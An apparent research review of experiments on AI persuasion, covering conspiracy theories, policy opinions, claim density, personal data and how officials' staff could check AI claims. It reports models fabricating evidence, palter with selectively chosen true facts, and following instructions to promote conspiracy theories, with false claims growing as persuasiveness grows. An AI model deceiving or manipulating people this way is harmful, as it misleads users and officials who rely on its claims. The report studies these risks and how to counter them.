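| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9 |
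| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1 |

Without the accuracy rule, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, and the model tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of the conversations where it was assigned to do so. One participant went from 49 to 99 percent sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

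Although the averages were equal, large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16 percent of them moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for it. The AI could persuade many people that a theory had some merit, but it was better at getting a smaller number to abandon one.

In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI that argued for the conspiracy theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the ratings favoured the AI that argued against it.

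The accuracy rule cut the AI's ability to promote theories by nearly two thirds and left its ability to refute them almost unchanged. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model did not. It often began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among participants in these conversations. The researchers recruited the accuracy group separately, and its members were about eleven years younger on average, which weakens the comparison.

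When the model did promote the theory under the accuracy rule, its effect was 64 percent as large as that of standard GPT-4o without the rule. It could imply something false by choosing suggestive facts, leaving out their context and placing them side by side. Checking each claim does not expose this technique, which is called paltering. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations without the rule, belief in the theory rose by about 11 points.

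When told to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction in at least 88 percent of conversations. A capable model can therefore resist such an instruction, but in early 2026 whether a model did so depended on its developer. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't show how current ones would behave.

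People who had heard false claims in favour of a theory then learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second AI rebutted the claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The person who had reached 99 percent on the aircraft theory ended at 10 percent. But this correction came within minutes, from a model that had been given the whole conversation. A misled official might never learn of it, or might learn only after signing a contract.

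### Mistaken facts and official decisions

Conspiracy theories usually contain claims that evidence can contradict. Someone who thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave can learn that a rod held it out. Officials also make factual mistakes, and an AI should be able to correct them similarly, or introduce new ones. If a minister prefers a patrol ship only because they wrongly think it is cheap to maintain, accurate figures could change the decision.

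But the minister may prefer the ship because the shipyard employs thousands of voters, because procurement law limits the choice, or because the party has promised the contract to a coalition partner. Maintenance costs are not relevant to any of these reasons. An AI could dispute the facts behind them, such as how many jobs the contract would bring, but it would then have to change the minister's priorities or find a way round the commitment. None of the conspiracy experiments tested whether an AI could do either.

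Loyalty does not always prevent persuasion. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found that short conversations with AI reduced belief in theories that have lasted for centuries and have deep religious and ethnic roots. However, participants could give up such a belief in a private survey without explaining it to anyone, while a minister who changes sides has to explain the change to the party.

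The AI also needs to know the person's real reasons for a belief. Survey participants typed theirs before the conversation began. An official's reasons may be confidential or embarrassing, and an AI that answers only the reasons given in public may not address the decisive one.

Officials also know more about their own field than most believers know about their theory, and may already have rejected the AI's arguments. In *Just the Facts*, people who said they had often heard the arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as others did, but people who had found those arguments weak changed theirs less. Officials who have examined a proposal and turned it down are more like the second group.

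A personal stake may also reduce the effect. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used the method on theories about COVID-19. They expected health beliefs to be harder to change because people care more about them. Belief fell 7.9 points more than in the control group when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and 13.8 points more when they thought the same AI was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker.

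Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that the label made no real difference for conspiracy theories in general. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about AI when the subject matters to them, or have become warier of it over time. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have made the human label look more effective than it was. Still, for an official who knows they are talking to an AI about their own work, 8 points is a more reasonable starting figure than 17.

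Officials have staff who can check an AI's claims before a decision, whereas survey participants could not check them during a ten-minute chat. Checking should protect officials against invented evidence, but it protects them less against true facts that an AI selects to mislead, because each fact will pass the check. To catch that, staff would have to ask what the AI left out.

People are also more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. In the last of the four experiments on promoting theories, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for a theory, private belief rose by 16 to 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of the increases in willingness to post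 was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share claims that could harm their reputation if they turn out to be false. Officials make many of their decisions in public and under their own names, so they have at least as much reason to hesitate.

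## Why dense evidence persuades, compared with psychological tactics

In the conspiracy experiments, banning evidence was the only change that clearly made the AI less persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran much larger experiments on what makes an AI persuasive on ordinary policy questions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain, 19 models and 707 policy positions, such as whether to build on low-quality green belt land. They varied the model's size, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. They also counted and checked the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations.

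The AI persuaded people more in conversation than with a written message. People who read a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved 6.1 points, and people who talked with it moved 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, readers moved 6.9 points and people who talked with it moved 3.6 points more. The written messages therefore had about two thirds of the effect of the conversations.

### Model size and training

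Researchers often measure a model's size by the amount of computation in its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. The persuasive effect rose by 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in this computation (95 percent interval 1.1 to 2.1). The researchers gave the same extra training to all the open models, which they could train further themselves, so that little apart from size differed. Among these models, the rise was 1.8 points.

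Among models that companies had trained further with undisclosed methods, size had no reliable connection with persuasiveness. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points. The March 2025 version, probably the same size, moved it by 11.8, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. If the overall trend continued, a model with a hundred times the computation of the leading models of the time would be 3.2 points more persuasive, which is less than the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o.

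The researchers also tried two ways of training models to persuade. In one, open models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, with no detectable gain in persuasiveness. The other used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

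The reward model added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3. It raised a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a good laptop from 5.9 points to 9.0, about level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Company-trained models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice among them to matter much.

Someone with a small open model and enough recorded conversations could make it as persuasive as a leading model from the previous year, so an official can't assume that only a leading AI company or a wealthy state could build a persuasive system.

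### Eight instructions

In each persuasive conversation, a computer randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The information instruction told it to lead with its strongest evidence, focus on facts the person probably didn't know, cite studies and avoid emotional appeals.

Three others came from research on how people persuade each other:

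- **Moral reframing** means arguing for a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. To someone who prizes personal responsibility, a persuader might present higher fuel duty as making drivers pay for the damage they cause.
- **Storytelling** starts from one person's experience and connects it to the issue. The researchers told the AI to describe someone it had recently spoken to online, so in practice it had to invent the person.
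- **Deep canvassing** comes from door-to-door campaigning. The persuader asks open questions, listens without judging, repeats back what they have heard, and only then offers reasons.

Under the norms instruction, the AI emphasized that similar people and respected figures already agreed. Under the debate instruction, it combined appeals common in parliamentary debates, such as fairness, history and cost, and rebutted objections. The last instruction described all six strategies and let the AI mix them.

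| Instruction | Lead over the basic instruction, all experiments (points) | Lead in the third experiment (points) | Claims per conversation in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free mix | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Basic | – | – | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
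| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

The AI moved opinion by 10.6 points under the information instruction, compared with 8.3 under the basic instruction. Deep canvassing and moral reframing moved opinion less than giving the AI no strategy.

The AI seems to have followed its instructions. GPT-4o scored 1,000 of the conversations on how much they used each strategy, and the strategy the researchers had asked for always had the highest average score, although no human checked these scores. The nine-minute format may have hurt deep canvassing, because an AI that spends its first turns asking questions has little time left to argue. The researchers add that people may find an AI less empathetic than a person, which would weaken tactics that depend on empathy.

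Human persuaders don't seem to have done better with these tactics either. In the contests Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, but those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The persuaders chose their own style, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized one. It also covers only opinions, and different tactics may work better for getting people to act.

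### Counting claims

To measure claim density, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had GPT-4o read every AI message and list the claims that someone could check, leaving out common knowledge. It would list a claim about how much fuel duty raised last year, for example, but not the fact that cars burn fuel. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), and the researchers treated anything above 50 as accurate.

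Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages and rated their accuracy. Their average results correlated with the automated results at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 GPT-4o, so the test is less informative about other models.

Instructions that produced more claims generally produced more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight instructions the interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The pattern also appeared when the researchers changed something other than the instruction. For instance, the reward model increased both claims and persuasion in the open models, and had less effect on both in the company-trained ones. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation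 in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and for 75 percent among company-trained models.

However, the researchers randomly assigned the AI's instructions, not the claims it made. An AI that follows the information instruction also cites more authorities, sounds more like an expert and spends less time on the listener's feelings, and any of these could contribute to its persuasiveness. The norms instruction is a clear exception to the pattern, because it led the AI to make 1.7 to 2.8 times as many claims as the basic instruction without any overall gain in persuasion. Many of those claims were presumably about who supported the policy, and such claims may persuade less than reasons to support it.

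The researchers also asked participants whether they felt they had learned a lot, a measure that doesn't depend on counting claims. The answers correlated even more strongly with persuasion, at 0.90. This is weaker support than it looks, because people who have just changed their minds may assume they learned something.

### An AI at human speed

A stronger test is to limit how much the AI can say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this with a restricted AI, which only tied with the coached debaters. It waited about 92 seconds before sending each message and had to write about as much as a debater, an average of 51 words.

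Models follow length instructions only loosely, so the researchers recalculated the target each day:

next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 57 halfway through, its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words, which would bring its final average to 51. The restricted AI averaged 55.

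Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). People talked with it for almost as many turns as with the ordinary AI, so early departures don't explain the drop. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. They also found it more human.

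Because people were randomly assigned to the fast or the restricted AI, this is good evidence that throughput causes most or all of the AI's lead over debaters. It is less conclusive about the role of claims, since the restriction changed the number of words, claims and the waiting time all at once. When the researchers analysed words and claims together, claims had the stronger link with persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 claims to 10 helps about as much as going from 20 to 40.

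But the number of claims alone can't easily explain why the debaters were as persuasive as the restricted AI. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies a total of only four or five. The debaters may have chosen better claims or used them more skilfully, or people may have responded to something else in their messages.

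### Why more claims might work

The team offers three explanations, which its data can't distinguish between. Claims may add up, each strengthening the case a little. Or most claims may have no effect on a given listener, but an AI that makes more of them is more likely to include one that matters to that person. Or people may not weigh the claims at all, and take a long list as a sign that the case is strong. The researchers also suggest that long, instant messages may leave people too little time to think of objections.

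To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could prepare a set of facts about fuel duty, show each participant a random number of them in random order, and ask for their opinion after each one. If each fact persuades a little, most people's opinions should shift in small steps. If a single fact persuades them, most people's opinions should stay the same and then shift sharply, at a different point for each person.

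If the number of claims alone impresses people, repetitive or barely relevant claims should work almost as well as good ones, and people should change their opinions without being able to recall the reasons. Researchers could separately test whether time to object matters by giving everyone the same long message and making half of them wait before they answer. The experiments described so far varied instructions, speed and length, but not how repetitive or relevant the claims were.

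So far there are only indirect clues about why dense evidence persuades. In *Just the Facts*, shorter replies with fewer claims worked just as well against conspiracy beliefs, which is some evidence against the idea that every claim adds something. The diminishing returns in the contests with debaters fit several of the explanations. If people differed greatly in which claim persuades them, an AI that knew more about its listener should do much better, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found only a small gain from personal data. They conclude that people mostly respond to the same arguments in similar ways. This counts against the idea that a single decisive claim persuades each person, provided the personal data was good enough to reveal which claim would work.

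### Models that did worse with more information

In two experiments, the information instruction did not make models from four companies more persuasive overall than a plain request to persuade (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). The 19,145 American participants considered either a $15 federal minimum wage or cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points the AI added to the share of people on its side.

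| Model | Date | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

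The information instruction reduced GPT-5's persuasive effect by nearly half and GPT-4.1's by about a quarter. The gains for Claude and Grok were within the margin of error, so the finding is best read as strong evidence that the instruction made OpenAI's models less persuasive and weak evidence that it made the others more persuasive. Averaged over all the models, the two instructions were about equally effective.

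Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten tactics. Prominent sources and numbers were not linked to opinion change. Suggesting something to do after the chat, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest link, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. But an AI may suggest a phone call because the person already seems to agree, so these ratings don't show what caused the change. Openly challenging the participant was linked to less persuasion, perhaps because the AI argued more with people who resisted.

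These results weaken the case for telling models to focus on information more than they weaken the case that making many factual claims persuades. The tactic ratings recorded how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the AI made. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts when simply asked to persuade, so telling them to focus on information may displace something useful. The contests with debaters can't show whether the instruction helps, because every AI in their opinion experiments received it. It may not have been the best choice for every model, in which case those contests understate what some models could do.

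The same study compared the AI with real campaign ads. On tuition, the AI moved 20.3 percent of people to its side on average, compared with 13.5 percent for a video of up to a minute featuring a human advocate. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 percent and 5.9 percent. The minimum wage comparison is less direct because the video failed to play, so the researchers substituted an adjusted estimate from an earlier experiment.

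### True and false claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81 percent of all the AI's claims as accurate in the experiments on model size and instructions. However, the settings that made the AI more persuasive usually made it less accurate. The table compares the information instruction with the average of the other seven instructions in the third experiment. Each cell gives the figure for the other seven first.

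| Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 |

The researchers also used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, given the AI, its instructions, its training and its access to personal data. Those conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

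False claims could be a cause of the extra persuasion or a side effect of producing so many claims. To find out, the researchers told one large Llama model to make up evidence whenever it thought a fabrication would persuade better than the truth. The model was 0.7 points less persuasive than under the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. But its share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment is weak evidence of how persuasive a model would be if it lied more.

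Fabrication clearly helped in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, probably because of the subject. An AI can find real facts on either side of a debate about fuel duty, but very few that support the claim that aircraft are secretly spraying.

Evidence conflicts on whether false claims persuade as well as true ones. Across conditions in the third experiment, each extra accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and each extra false claim with almost none. In the contests with debaters, true and false claims had about equally strong links with persuasion, and counting only the accurate ones predicted the results less well. Neither team randomly varied accuracy by a useful amount, so the models that made the most false claims may also have differed in other ways that made them less persuasive.

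Listeners rarely noticed the falsehoods. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers barely correlated with the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). False claims were linked to the feeling of having learned a lot as closely as true ones were. The models in these contests varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders, so an AI can win without being careless with facts.

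### When the listener has fact-checkers

A rough calculation suggests that fact-checking by an official's staff might remove only a small part of the persuasive effect. In the 500 most persuasive conversations, about 7 of the 22 or so claims per conversation were false. If a minister's staff found all seven and the minister disregarded them, the effect would fall by about 2 of its 15.9 points, at 0.3 points per claim, or by less if false claims add almost nothing. This assumes that finding the false claims wouldn't change the minister's opinion of everything else.

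Finding that a third of the claims are false could do more damage to the AI's credibility. Quiz takers followed Claude less often once it had misled them, and an official whose staff report seven errors likewise has reason to distrust the other claims. But someone who wants to influence officials can choose a more accurate model. Even the August 2024 GPT-4o moved opinion by 10.4 points, and 84 percent of its claims were accurate under the information instruction, so staff would have found only one or two errors.

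How staff should respond depends on why the claims persuade. If a single claim convinced the minister that the rival patrol ship is unsafe, checking that claim could undo most of the effect, as long as the minister can identify it. If the length of the list impressed the minister, staff would do better to point out how few of the claims bear on the choice of ship, even if all of them are true. If the minister had no time to think of objections, a day's delay and a written reply from an opponent might help more than checking the claims.

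The number of claims makes them hard for people to check. If verifying a claim takes ten minutes, checking the 37 claims in one conversation with an unrestricted AI would take about six hours. Automated checking removes much of this work. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims in under seven weeks with a model available in early 2025, and its ratings were close to those of professionals. However, that model checked claims against what it could find on the web, so it would be much less useful for a claim about an unpublished budget, a confidential negotiation or a classified weapon.

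Staff also need a record of the conversation, because they can't check the claims if the minister remembers only the conclusion.

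## What personal data adds

In most experiments so far, the AI knew little about its listeners beyond what they typed. With more information, it could choose arguments to suit each person, which researchers call personalization. Officials are obvious targets because a minister's speeches, votes and career are public, and someone determined could find out much more. Some experiments found that personal data made the AI much more persuasive, but the largest experiment found almost no gain.

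### The choice of comparison

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. When GPT-4 had six facts about a participant, the odds of agreement were 81 percent higher than with a human opponent who lacked those facts. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over a human was 22 percent. Dividing the unrounded odds ratios (1.812 ÷ 1.219) gives about 1.49, so the estimated gain from the facts alone is about 49 percent. Salvi and colleagues give the same figure in their correction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 percent lower odds to 128 percent higher, so the facts may have helped GPT-4 a great deal or not at all.

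Human debaters who received the same six facts did slightly worse than those who did not, though the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4's messages were similar in length, tone and reading difficulty with or without the facts. If the facts helped GPT-4, they probably did so by changing which arguments it chose.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported more consistent gains in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). In studies with 1,788 participants, they tested advertisements and political appeals that ChatGPT had written to suit a particular psychological trait, such as extraversion or a strong sense of loyalty. People responded significantly better to messages that matched their own trait in 20 of 33 tests, and the difference was in the same direction in ten more.

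Most of these tests compared a message that suited the reader with one written for a different personality, such as an introvert's iPhone ad shown to an extravert. If the matching ad did better, it could have been unusually good or the other unusually bad, as Matz and colleagues acknowledge. A persuader needs to know whether a tailored message beats a good message written for everybody. Matz and colleagues made that comparison in their last study, with 297 people whose personality scores they already had. People who saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than those who saw a generic ad. For a pair of sneakers, the difference was not significant.

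*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote each participant a message on one of four political issues, such as support for NATO. The experiment compared messages that used the participant's real demographic and political attributes with messages that used false ones and messages that used none.

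| Message | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Tailored to the wrong attributes | 3.1 |
| Tailored to the right attributes | 4.8 |
| Not tailored | 6.2 |

In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, correctly tailored messages were 1.7 points more persuasive than incorrectly tailored ones but 1.4 points less persuasive than the untailored message. Without the untailored message, tailoring would have appeared to help. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the p-value for the second implies that correct tailoring was between about 3.6 points worse and 0.8 points better than no tailoring.

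*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* found a similar pattern in two studies of charitable giving. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals in both studies, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one. The 2024 review *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* likewise concludes that tailored messages are rarely more effective than the single message that works best across the whole population.

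The studies also measured different outcomes. Matz and colleagues mostly asked people how persuasive they found a message, or what they would pay. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) also used persuasiveness ratings in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, and found that people rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the ads suited their openness to new experience. Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions on the issue. People can rate a message highly without changing their minds. In one study by Matz and colleagues, participants rated climate speeches that fitted their politics as more effective, but were not significantly more willing to donate to the politician giving them.

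### What the AI knew

Teeny and Matz objected in a letter that Hackenburg and Margetts had used the wrong kind of data, since demographic facts reveal much less about a person than psychological traits do. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that party, race and age strongly shape political opinions, and that campaigns can obtain this information but not personality scores. They agreed that tailoring might need richer data than many people expected. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, notes that studies using psychological data tended to find gains from tailoring while studies using demographic data did not, but that the studies differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

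More demographic data did not help either. In the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, each extra attribute added 0.13 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and messages written from nine attributes did no better than those written from one. They suggest that GPT-4 may be wrong about what particular groups think, or may reduce each group to a stereotype. Either problem could also arise with an official. For example, an AI told only that someone is a retired general may address its arguments to an imagined typical general instead of to that person.

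Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, gave GPT-4 a fuller description of each person, including income, occupation, religion, city, party and opinions on the issue, which was immigration in one experiment and school teaching in the other. They told GPT-4 to use the information without mentioning it. The tailored message and a generic one both moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. Each experiment had about 1,800 people, enough to detect a difference of more than about 1.5 points.

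The strongest evidence on conversation comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, who tried three ways of using personal data in their large experiments:

- adding the participant's opinion and written reasons to the AI's instructions
- training the AI on earlier conversations, about half of which included this information and nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI
- giving the same information to the reward model that chose the AI's replies

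Personalization added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal data contributed about a twentieth of that shift.

This result helps interpret the experiments on conspiracy theories, in which the AI always had participants' written reasons in advance. On policy issues, having those reasons beforehand made little difference. The most likely explanation is that people state their reasons in the conversation anyway, so an AI without the data soon learns them.

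Tailoring can also make an AI less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an invented city should follow its experts' advice and set money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. An AI then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. It told some participants that it would explain things in terms of their job, studies or hobbies, and drew its analogies from them. This made it less persuasive. Adding greetings, praise and emojis removed the loss, but the combination was no more persuasive than a plain, impersonal AI.

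Yazan and colleagues also describe work by Lin and colleagues that shows why a control group matters. After three experiments on political persuasion, an analysis of the conversations suggested that personalization was the chatbot's most effective tactic. In a fourth experiment, Lin and colleagues withheld personalization from a control group and found no significant difference in persuasion.

| Study | What the AI knew | Compared with | Result |
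|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment, party | The same AI without the facts | 49 percent higher odds of agreement, not significant |
| Matz and colleagues | One personality trait | A generic ad | Clear gain for a trip, none for sneakers |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political attributes | An untailored message | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
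| Argyle and colleagues | Detailed background and views on the issue | A generic message | No detectable difference |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinion, written reasons and, in some tests, nine other facts | The same AI without the data | 0.43 points higher |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or studies, and hobbies | The same arguments without personal references | Lower |

### The arithmetic of tailoring

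Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. The gain is the average effect of each person's best message, minus the average effect of the one message that works best for everyone:

gain = average over people of [max over m of e(p, m)] − max over m of [average over people of e(p, m)]

Here e(p, m) is the effect of message m on person p.

Suppose a campaign has eight arguments for raising fuel duty, and each moves opinion by 10 points on average. Suppose also that each argument's effect varies from person to person along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that how well one argument works on a person doesn't predict how well the others will. The largest of the eight effects is then, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. A persuader who always knew each person's best argument would gain 1.42 × 3, or about 4.3 points, moving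 opinion by 14.3 points instead of 10.

No persuader has perfect knowledge. If the persuader's predictions correlate at 0.3 with the true differences, the gain falls to 0.3 × 4.3, or 1.3 points. The table gives the gain in points for other values, still with eight equally good arguments.

| Variation between people (standard deviation) | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Perfect knowledge |
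|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 points | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 6 points | 0.9 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 8.5 |

The 0.43-point gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured fits two different cases in this table. In one, people vary by only 1 point and the AI predicts the differences moderately well, so even a perfect file on an official would raise the gain to just 1.4 points. In the other, people vary by 3 points and the AI predicts the differences badly, so better data could raise the gain to as much as 4.3 points. The experiments don't show which case is closer to the truth.

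The calculation overstates the gain from tailoring in one respect, because it assumes that arguments are equally good on average, and real ones rarely are. If one argument averages 10 points and another 8, and the effect of each varies by 3 points between people, knowing exactly which works better on each person adds 0.9 points, compared with 1.7 if both averaged 10. If the predictions correlate at only 0.3 with the truth, the gain falls to 0.03 points, because the persuader should nearly always use the argument with the higher average. This may be why strong generic messages are so hard to beat.

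Knowing that someone is easy to persuade doesn't help a persuader choose between arguments. Matz and colleagues found no benefit from matching messages to people high in agreeableness, and suggested that such people may respond to persuasion of any kind.

Sample size also helps explain why small studies conflict. If people's final answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their starting opinions, an experiment needs about 340 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4.3-point gain, and about 3,700 for a 1.3-point gain. Salvi and colleagues had about 150 debates for each kind of opponent. An experiment of that size will usually miss a modest gain, and when it does detect one, its estimate will often be too large by chance.

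### Posting histories, body signals and simulated listeners

Researchers have begun to test richer information than survey answers. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, studied whether a person's past writing helps predict what will persuade them. They used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit comments that change it. Their system searched each person's earlier posts and comments, 784 on average, for relevant entries, summarized them as a profile, and predicted whether a particular comment would change the person's view.

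The profile improved the predictions only slightly. For one large Llama model, the chance of ranking a successful comment above an unsuccessful one rose from 65 to 68 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. For GPT-4o mini, it fell slightly. The F1 score, which combines the share of successful comments the model finds with how often its predictions of success are correct, rose from 33 to 47 percent for the Llama model. Summaries of the person's whole history helped less, and with GPT-4o mini they did worse than no profile. The useful details differed from one post to the next, so a large file may help little unless the persuader knows which parts matter. Park and colleagues only predicted outcomes, unlike the researchers who ran a trial of AI comments on the same forum.

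Unlike a file of personal data, signals from the body can change during a conversation. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment in which 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen themselves. In half of the conversations, the AI received the participant's heart rate and pupil size after each turn.

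Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the AI 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. Across all the conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the AI's position with sensing than without it, also on a seven-point scale. That is about 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale. It is over twenty times the gain that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found, but the interval runs from about 1 point to 18. Among the conversations the team could score, opinions moved towards the AI in 25 of 47 with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

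The signals may not explain why sensing made the AI more persuasive. The AI received them along with instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and Wei and colleagues removed both in the other conversations. With sensing on, the AI asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might have been more persuasive regardless of the person's pulse. After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in rated persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. The drop could be a reaction to the disclosure or an effect of the later conversations. A larger experiment that gave one group false signals would show whether the data matter.

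Simulations suggest that personal data helps persuasion more, but they are weaker evidence. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) had ten leading models try to influence simulated people, each played by another language model from a written profile. When the persuading models could read the profile, their scores for changing the listener's views or behaviour rose by 18 percent on average. False profiles had little effect.

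A simulated listener behaves according to its profile, so a persuader who has read the profile already knows much of what determines its responses. Real people don't follow a written description of themselves, and nobody has a complete one. The model that played the listeners also scored the conversations. When Han and colleagues compared 50 conversations involving five real people with matching simulations, the persuasion scores correlated at only 0.45. The 18 percent figure shows that models can use accurate personal information when it determines the listener's behaviour, but not how much a minister's biography determines how the minister behaves.

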